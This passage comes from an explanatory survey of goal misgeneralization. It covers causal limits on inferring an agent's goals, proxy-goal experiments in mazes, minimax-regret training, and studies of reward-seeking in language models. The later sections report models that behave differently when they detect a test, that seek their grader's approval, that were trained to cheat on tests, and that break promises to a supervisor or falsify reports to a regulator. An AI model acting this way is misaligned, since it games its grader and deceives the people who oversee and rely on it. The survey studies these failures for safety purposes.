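
The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least −0.56. For the opposite gap, Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of −1, which is uninformative. Bellot and colleagues note that the theorem's bounds are not always as tight as possible, and here the formula allows treatment 1 a success rate of 111%. Capping that rate at 100% raises the lower bound to −0.89. The observer cannot rule out either treatment, but knows more than under Theorem 3.

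Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its past behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Under one definition, an agent is fair if it believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the training data can never rule out that an agent is perfectly fair by this standard, or establish that it is even close.

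### An agent with a proxy goal

So far the observer has known the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has internalized a proxy, Y∗, such as its own concept of a patient's health, instead of the measured recovery Y. They assume that, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, Y∗ also indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers.

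Treatment 1 cured the 40% of patients who had Z = 1, so the proxy counts at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of all patients as successes. The assumption does not restrict how the proxy treats patients who failed to recover, so treatment 0 could score as high as 1. The lowest possible gaps become:

Δ(1 over 0) ≥ 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64

Δ(0 over 1) ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82

If we don't assume a link between the proxy and recovery, 0.9 becomes 0, both limits fall to −1, and the data don't help predict the AI's choice.

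Bellot and colleagues think this suggests that behaviour under a proxy goal could be bounded in settings that are constrained enough. However, an assumption of this form can never rule out a decision, because a fraction minus 1 is never above zero. For example, a proxy that counted every patient as a success would satisfy the assumption, and an AI with that proxy would rate every treatment equally.

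The observer also needs to know that the proxy usually counts failures as failures. In the earlier case, 90% of patients had Z = 1, and treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. If the proxy agrees with the measured outcome 90% of the time for both successes and failures, treatment 1 scores at least 0.81 by the proxy and treatment 0 at most about 0.6, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0.

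An agent with a proxy goal can therefore be predictable, but only where training included enough cases like the new ones.

### Whether real agents fit the assumptions

All these results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility in a single causal model and takes the shift into account. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which does not. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. An observer who treated the thermostat as a grounded agent that knew about the change would expect it to reverse its behaviour. Similarly, the medical AI would keep using treatment 1 if it did not know about the second drug, so an agent that is unaware of a shift can be easier to predict than one that reasons about it.

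There is some reason to expect capable agents to behave like utility maximizers. Levine points out that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may favour agents with consistent preferences. But maximizing expected utility exactly requires far more computation than any real agent has.

Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions. If the agent reliably notices only differences in utility larger than some amount λ, the observer can rule out d∗ only when the lowest gap exceeds λ. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment are slightly wrong, the observer has to consider a wider set of models. When they let the probabilities in the medical example be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the limits fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and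 −0.88. They estimated these limits by random sampling, which did not reach the exact worst cases of −0.6 and −0.9.

These relaxations still assume that the same model guides the agent in both environments. An experiment with small neural networks shows how that assumption can fail. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking that they nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy.

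The researchers then tested strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Some networks accepted these and others rejected them, as expected from the two rules. A third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using that rule in training, because it would have misclassified half of the incorrect strings there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Anyone who assumed that the networks followed one of the two successful rules on all strings would have wrongly predicted this group's behaviour.

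Bellot and colleagues list other limits of their work: it excludes feedback loops, assumes unlimited data, and does not cover agents that follow fixed rules, such as never taking a harmful action whatever its expected utility. Richens and Everitt's method of recovering a causal model also needs unlimited data. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments that method would need if the observer saw only individual actions instead of exact policies.

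An agent may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if behaviour depends on cues that a test is under way, a finite set of tests may not be enough to determine whether a system is aligned. This fits the framework of Bellot and colleagues. If every observed case contains the cue, removing it changes every case, so the preference gap is again unconstrained.

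### Evidence from inside the agent

The observer could tell which treatment the medical AI prefers if they knew that, in the AI's model, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. The success rates among patients who already had Z = 1 would then apply to everyone. These rates are 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the range.

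Behaviour alone cannot generally supply such facts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each needs two of the three. Levine adds that recovering the goal and the model together from behaviour is impossible without further assumptions, because many combinations produce the same behaviour. (An observer who could apply every shift could measure both, but only by assuming that the agent knows each shift and responds optimally.)

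The same difficulty affects developers who try to train a system to be honest. Friedl and colleagues consider questions whose answers the developers cannot observe directly. One system might report its own beliefs, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are always correct in training, both systems score perfectly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system.

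Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, could help distinguish systems that behave alike. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved as a reason to look inside the agent. Arghal and Chen's team asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a maze to a goal square, and in some mazes they added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

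The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence lets us check an agent's beliefs instead of assuming they match the environment. A wrong turn might reflect a mistaken map rather than a different goal. But a map of the current maze does not show what the agent expects to happen if the maze's rules change.

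Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a model's internal activity to predict whether its answers would be right on tasks such as deciding whether an item's price falls within a given range. They located the activity that carries the key intermediate step. For each new question, they copied this activity into the model's processing of questions it was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. On eight of ten altered tasks, this check was the best predictor of whether the model's answer was right. When they changed the currency format, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence.

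This method predicts whether the model's answer is correct, not what goals the model has, and it needs the model's internal activity on the new question. It could therefore detect a mistake as the model makes it, but not predict the mistake from training data.

Li and colleagues used each network's attention, which controls how much it draws on each part of the input, to forecast whether it would apply the nesting rule to new strings. In some networks, the attention pattern on training strings separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, so the attention patterns helped to predict a difference that training behaviour had not revealed.

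The pattern did not always cause the behaviour it predicted. When the researchers removed one common version of it, the networks followed the nesting rule more often. The approach also required many networks whose behaviour on the new strings was already known, and the researchers had to know which rules to look for. Developers of a large AI system usually have neither the networks nor that knowledge.

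## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents that learn the wrong goal

Experimenters can build the training environment and decide how often the intended goal and a proxy favour different behaviour, whereas observers cannot change an agent's training. Most of these experiments use simple video games and mazes.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a collection of games whose levels are generated automatically. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so they had to learn general skills instead of relying on memorized routes.

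In CoinRun, the researchers varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of every training level, and the agents learned to reach coins anywhere. For agents that had trained with the coin always at the end, making the coin invisible in the test levels barely changed the reward they earned. This suggests that they collected coins there only by accident.

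"Reaching the end of the level" could mean running to the right or getting to the wall at the end. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept running right. The training method produces an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and did not change significantly when a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

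In a maze game, the agent controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

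Another version of the maze tested whether agents attend to colour or shape. In training, the target was a yellow line. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designers meant the agent to collect lines, this was goal misgeneralization. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the agent's inductive biases.

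A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. In the game Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

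Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game with apples, monsters and shields. An apple earns 1 point, a collision with a monster loses 1 point, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so they learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake. The short episodes contained some evidence about the goal, since agents earned points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well in training.

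An agent can also cause a distribution shift itself. In another game, the agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always raised its score. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent never recovered.

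### Distinguishing levels in training and in use

The episodes with monsters raise the question of how much evidence about the goal is enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues answer it for environments that consist of many levels. They sort the levels by comparing an intended goal with a proxy:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
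- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than C.

Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy scores 0 on the intended goal. Most other mazes are distinguishing for some value of C.

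The distribution shift is a change in the mix of levels. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in use are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. For example, let α = 0.01, β = 0.95 and C = 0.5, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What ordinary training allows

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected score on the training mix. Real training never exactly reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy within a tolerance ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy and falls short on the intended goal by more than β × C.

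Let ε = 0.02, and take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, choosing the harmful way of doing so in distinguishing levels. In training, it loses nothing on 99% of levels and at most 1 on the rest:

training shortfall ≤ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training could end with this policy. In use, the policy loses more than 0.5 on 95% of levels:

shortfall in use > 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

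The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the intended goal also falls within the tolerance, and inductive biases help determine which policy training finds.

Increasing the share of distinguishing levels does not immediately remove the problem. If the share were 5%, a policy could lose an average of 0.4 on those levels and still be within the tolerance, because 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Longer training should help by reducing ε.

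### What minimax regret guarantees

The alternative is to train for *minimax expected regret*, which means looking for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all mixes of levels. By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible falls short by at most ε in use.

The policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of levels, including the one in use, compared with more than 0.475 in the earlier example. This bound does not depend on the training share α or the proxy.

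Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

It follows from the definitions that low regret across a set of situations excludes misgeneralization within that set, and the theorem turns this fact into a training objective. The tolerance of 0.02 is much harder to achieve with minimax training than with ordinary training, because the agent has to be within 0.02 on the worst levels anyone could choose, not just on average. The theorem does not show that any practical method can do this.

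In practice, a second program called the *adversary* searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If it only finds a mix of levels whose regret is within 0.03 of the worst, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.05.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose even the best policy has a regret of 0.3 on some mix, because it has to guess which level it is in. Training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below about 0.3 on other mixes. Even if zero regret is achievable on the mix in use, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's regret there is at most 0.32.

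Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried having the adversary look for levels where the agent scores badly. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it chose were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner levels. The agents learned nothing useful from these unsolvable mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly gains nothing by choosing it.

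### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, where reaching the dish is the proxy. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

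The experiments compared three training methods. *Domain randomization* draws levels from the fixed training mix. *Prioritized level replay* keeps a list of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. *ACCEL* does the same, but also adds edited copies of the levels on its list. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

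Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible score. One version of the adversary used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. Another computed the true maximum, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible collection orders for every level.

| Training method | Best possible score | Result on distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Not needed | Pursued the proxy until the training share was about 10% (corner, keys) or 1% (dish) |
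| Level replay | Highest so far | Least robust regret-based method overall, but reached the cheese at a 1% share in the corner maze |
| ACCEL | Highest so far | Reached the cheese at a 1% share in the corner maze; did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests |
| ACCEL | Computed exactly | Robust in all three games at every share above zero |

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimates. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, although it missed the other two. Chests are scarce in the levels that distinguish the goals, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by chance, and the adversary overlooks these levels. In this case, ACCEL's extra freedom to edit levels made the problem worse.

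More training helped domain randomization only a little. In the dish maze, with a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels, agents trained this way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how prominent the proxy is. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When they encoded the dish's position once, every method was fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies of its position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels.

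### The adversary as a source of interventions

An adversary that moves the cheese intervenes on its position, just as the researchers intervened on the coin's position in the CoinRun test levels. The adversary does this during training, so it can supply the situations that the coverage condition requires.

The adversary does not need a description of the proxy. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere within reach, so a search for high regret finds those levels. If the mouse later adopts a different proxy, its regret will be high in different levels, and the search can find those too.

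Level replay, however, can only select from the levels that the training mix produces. If the cheese is always in the corner, none of those levels are useful. Editing a level can be a real intervention. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the original training mix contained no levels that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

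The approach therefore assumes that developers can generate distinguishing levels, or at least train on them once they find them. This is easy for a maze in a simulator, but it would be much harder for a system whose behaviour might change after a war or a financial crisis.

It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often make mistakes in unusual cases, and minimax training could make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for going to the corner in 1 level out of 100,000. A mouse that always goes for the cheese loses at most 0.00001 on average, so the error would barely affect ordinary training. But the mouse's apparent regret in the faulty level could be close to 1, and an adversary that found this level would use it repeatedly.

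### When more information makes a learner worse

Similar failures occur when a system learns by copying an expert instead of from a reward. In the main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. The network can copy the driver accurately by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. A network whose images leave out the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives better.

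De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in five simple control tasks and video games. They gave one learner the usual input and a second learner the same input plus the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the video games. The second learner needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not seen, but scored lower when it played.

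In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, a network given the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. But it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4.

De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by intervening to find out which inputs mattered. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then ran it with different subsets, recorded the total reward for each run, and used these totals to estimate how much each input helped or hurt. In two control tasks, after a few dozen runs, this method identified the true causes and performed nearly as well as the learner without the extra input.

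Besides the recordings, the method needed either rewards from new runs or further answers from the expert. Asking the expert did not work in the video games. The method also needed each input to represent a separate feature of the situation. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one task so that each mixed several features, performance fell.

Later methods obtain the missing information in other ways. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that varies only the task's starting state to identify confounding inputs, then hides them. It does this without asking the expert or using a reward. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, which indicate the parts of the scene that influence their decisions.

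The car that never brakes treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. This is not goal misgeneralization as defined earlier, because the car lacks a skill rather than competently pursuing another goal. But *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) points out that the same kind of confusion can produce a wrong goal, and gives CoinRun as an example.

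### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers often cannot write down a reward, so they train a model of it from judgments about which of two attempts at a task is better. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check the result. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

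| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The optimization worked as intended. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful robot, which folded its arm and spun, scored an average of 45 under the learned reward, compared with 3 for the successful robot.

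In the feeding task, the learned reward was very accurate but still failed, because the spoon approached the mouth from in front in nearly all the recorded attempts. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward tracked a signed difference in position, which keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance in centimetres and the learned reward is minus the signed difference. A spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth scores −30 on both rewards, and a spoon at the mouth scores 0 on both. A spoon 20 cm behind the mouth scores −20 on the true reward but +20 on the learned one, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

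Almost none of the comparisons covered this region, so testing on new comparisons of the same kind could not reveal the mistake. The robot then moved into the region because the learned reward was highest there. Optimization caused the distribution shift, as in the game with the trees.

Tien and colleagues also removed inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints. In the reaching task, success rose almost in proportion to the number of inputs they removed. Across their experiments, higher accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably lead to better behaviour and sometimes accompanied worse behaviour.

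They distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization because the learned reward was itself wrong. But it matters for minimax regret, which depends on a correct reward in unusual levels. A reward learned from preferences is most likely to be wrong in those levels, so the adversary could train the agent towards the mistake.

### What small simulated worlds can show

In the maze experiments with domain randomization, the share of distinguishing levels changed while the network, the reward and the length of training stayed the same. That share must therefore have caused the difference in what the agents pursued.

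These experiments do not show how often the problem arises in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed other players around the coloured spheres is an exception, because another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed during training lead the agent to pursue a wrong goal when changed.

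The thresholds also differ from game to game, so nobody could use them to decide how much variety a larger system needs.

In a maze, researchers know which features might matter and can vary all of them. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It was meant to arrange meetings wherever the user preferred, but it might have learned to book restaurants instead. The two goals would have led to the same behaviour until the pandemic, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in training. Minimax regret does not solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can create. Even in the corner maze, the adversary could not change the cheese's colour or shape.

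Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding the levels where an agent fails. Estimates of regret would also have to improve, since nobody can compute the best possible score for most real tasks, such as advising a patient.

The agents in these games also learned everything from the game itself. An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level has no other information about what coins are for. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before its developers reward it for anything. This could make the intended goal easier to learn, or it could give the model more proxies to learn instead.

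## Experiments on what language models learn to pursue

Unlike an agent that has only ever played CoinRun, a language model can know that something scores its behaviour, because people have written a great deal about how developers train such models. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader*, such as a set of software tests or a second model, scores the model's answers. The model could therefore learn to pursue the grader's approval as a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

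*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This includes a model that seeks approval only so that its developers will leave it unmodified, but not one that scores well out of habit, without any notion of a grader.

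None of the following experiments involved fitting a causal graph or testing a transportability theorem. Reading their results in causal terms is an interpretation, and others are possible.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, needed situations in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. Describing such a conflict in the prompt works badly because a capable model may recognize it as a test. One model called the grader's stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

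The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test using *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented news articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. These documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model could have imitated that behavior.

Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs with comprehensions that the two copies write, the measure is:

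gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general fondness for comprehensions raises both shares and largely cancels out.

An earlier version of the method, which taught the model only one party's preference, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and used comprehensions. Telling the model that the two parties have opposite preferences blocks this inference.

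The developers' wishes normally influence what the grader rewards, so the two are correlated. The documents set the model's beliefs about each one separately, much as moving the coin breaks its link to the end of the level. But fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of text could change more than those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues matched the two parties' documents for quantity, variety and tone, but acknowledge that some other feature could still favour one party.

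The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it had been trained to please. When the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, swapping those preferences changed the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version had a slight bias towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already had this bias, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome it. A change in bias between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the size of the bias in one version.

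### Results from one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability by reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

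The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One copy believed that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other believed the reverse. The last column applies the formula above to the published percentages:

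| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

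The documents did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it broke its promise about as often before it had read any of them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though it learned at the same time that the leadership does not. One would expect this if the grader's supposed preference mattered more to the model than the leadership's.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average rose only from 2 to 15 points.

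### Other ways to read the gap

Højmark and colleagues examined whether the results arose because later checkpoints absorb documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They found that neither explanation accounted for the results. The pairs without the grader are also evidence against these explanations, since better absorption should have widened the gap in every pair. On some tasks, though, the models seldom recalled the documents, so a small gap there may be weak evidence of what they were pursuing.

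The effect may also be particular to certain training runs. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not replicate the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

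Even where the gap is real, several motives could produce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, some similar motives are at least comparably plausible, and that these carry different risks. A model that wants a high score on the current task and a model that wants to avoid modification would both follow the grader in these tests, but they might behave differently when nobody is grading. The experiment can distinguish following the grader's wishes from following the developers' wishes, but it can't identify which motive leads a model to follow the grader.

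Højmark and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of graders in the company's model Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was partly causing the original behaviour.

### How training spreads a trait

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues point out that arguments about why reinforcement learning would make a model more attentive to its grader have been mostly qualitative. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Two other recent works borrow equations from evolutionary biology for the same purpose.

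*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the *Price equation*. Let z be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's frequency, with an average of 1. If training only changes how often the model gives each answer, then:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it mentions the grader in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, or 60% overall. If a training step multiplies the frequency of correct answers by 1.2 and of incorrect answers by 0.8, the model then mentions the grader in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of answers. The increase of 0.04 equals the covariance between mentioning the grader and the frequency multiplier, consistent with the equation.

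The reward in this example depends only on correctness, so the trait spreads even though it isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates the effect in a small artificial policy, where the reward depends on an action's quality and the trait only correlates with quality. The trait became more frequent when the correlation was positive and less frequent when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

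A covariance is observational evidence, as in the puzzle of X and Y. It is the same whether thinking about the grader helps a model find correct answers or is only correlated with them. So a trait can become common in training for a reason that no longer holds in a new environment.

The second equation follows a behaviour's log-odds, L = logit(p), where p is how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose its reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives. The simplest equation of this type is:

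change in L per batch = learning constant × g

If the right-hand side is 0.05, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 60% after 100 batches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of this type to a language model. The model's developers fitted the learning constant on one run and measured everything else before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in each reward component correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The approach also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

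Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early differences between strategies grow, so the model's starting point matters a great deal. Another possible explanation for reward-seeking in a particular run is therefore that the model was more inclined to seek reward from the start.

### Variety and the grader

*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, varied training may not get a language model to pursue the intended goal, even though it got CoinRun agents to seek the coin.

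A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run has 100 batches, divided equally among some number of environments. Each time a strategy succeeds in a batch, the natural logarithm of its weight rises by 0.1. A local habit, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, gains weight only in its own environment, while reward-seeking, or seeking the grader's approval, gains weight in all of them. The log weight of reward-seeking starts 7 below that of each local habit, which makes it about 1,100 times rarer at the start.

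| Environments | Gain of each local habit | Gain of reward-seeking | Final position of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Still 1,100 times rarer |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.6 times as common |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 times as common |

The amount of training is the same in every row. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and that its advantage never shrinks as the model improves. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diversity can similarly offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires diversity to increase by a roughly constant factor.

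But plenty of other strategies transfer too. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same goes for working out what the user wants and doing it. In the calculation above, that strategy would also gain 10 units in every row. Variety hurts local habits, then, but it does not favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. The trouble is that it does not favour the intended goal either:

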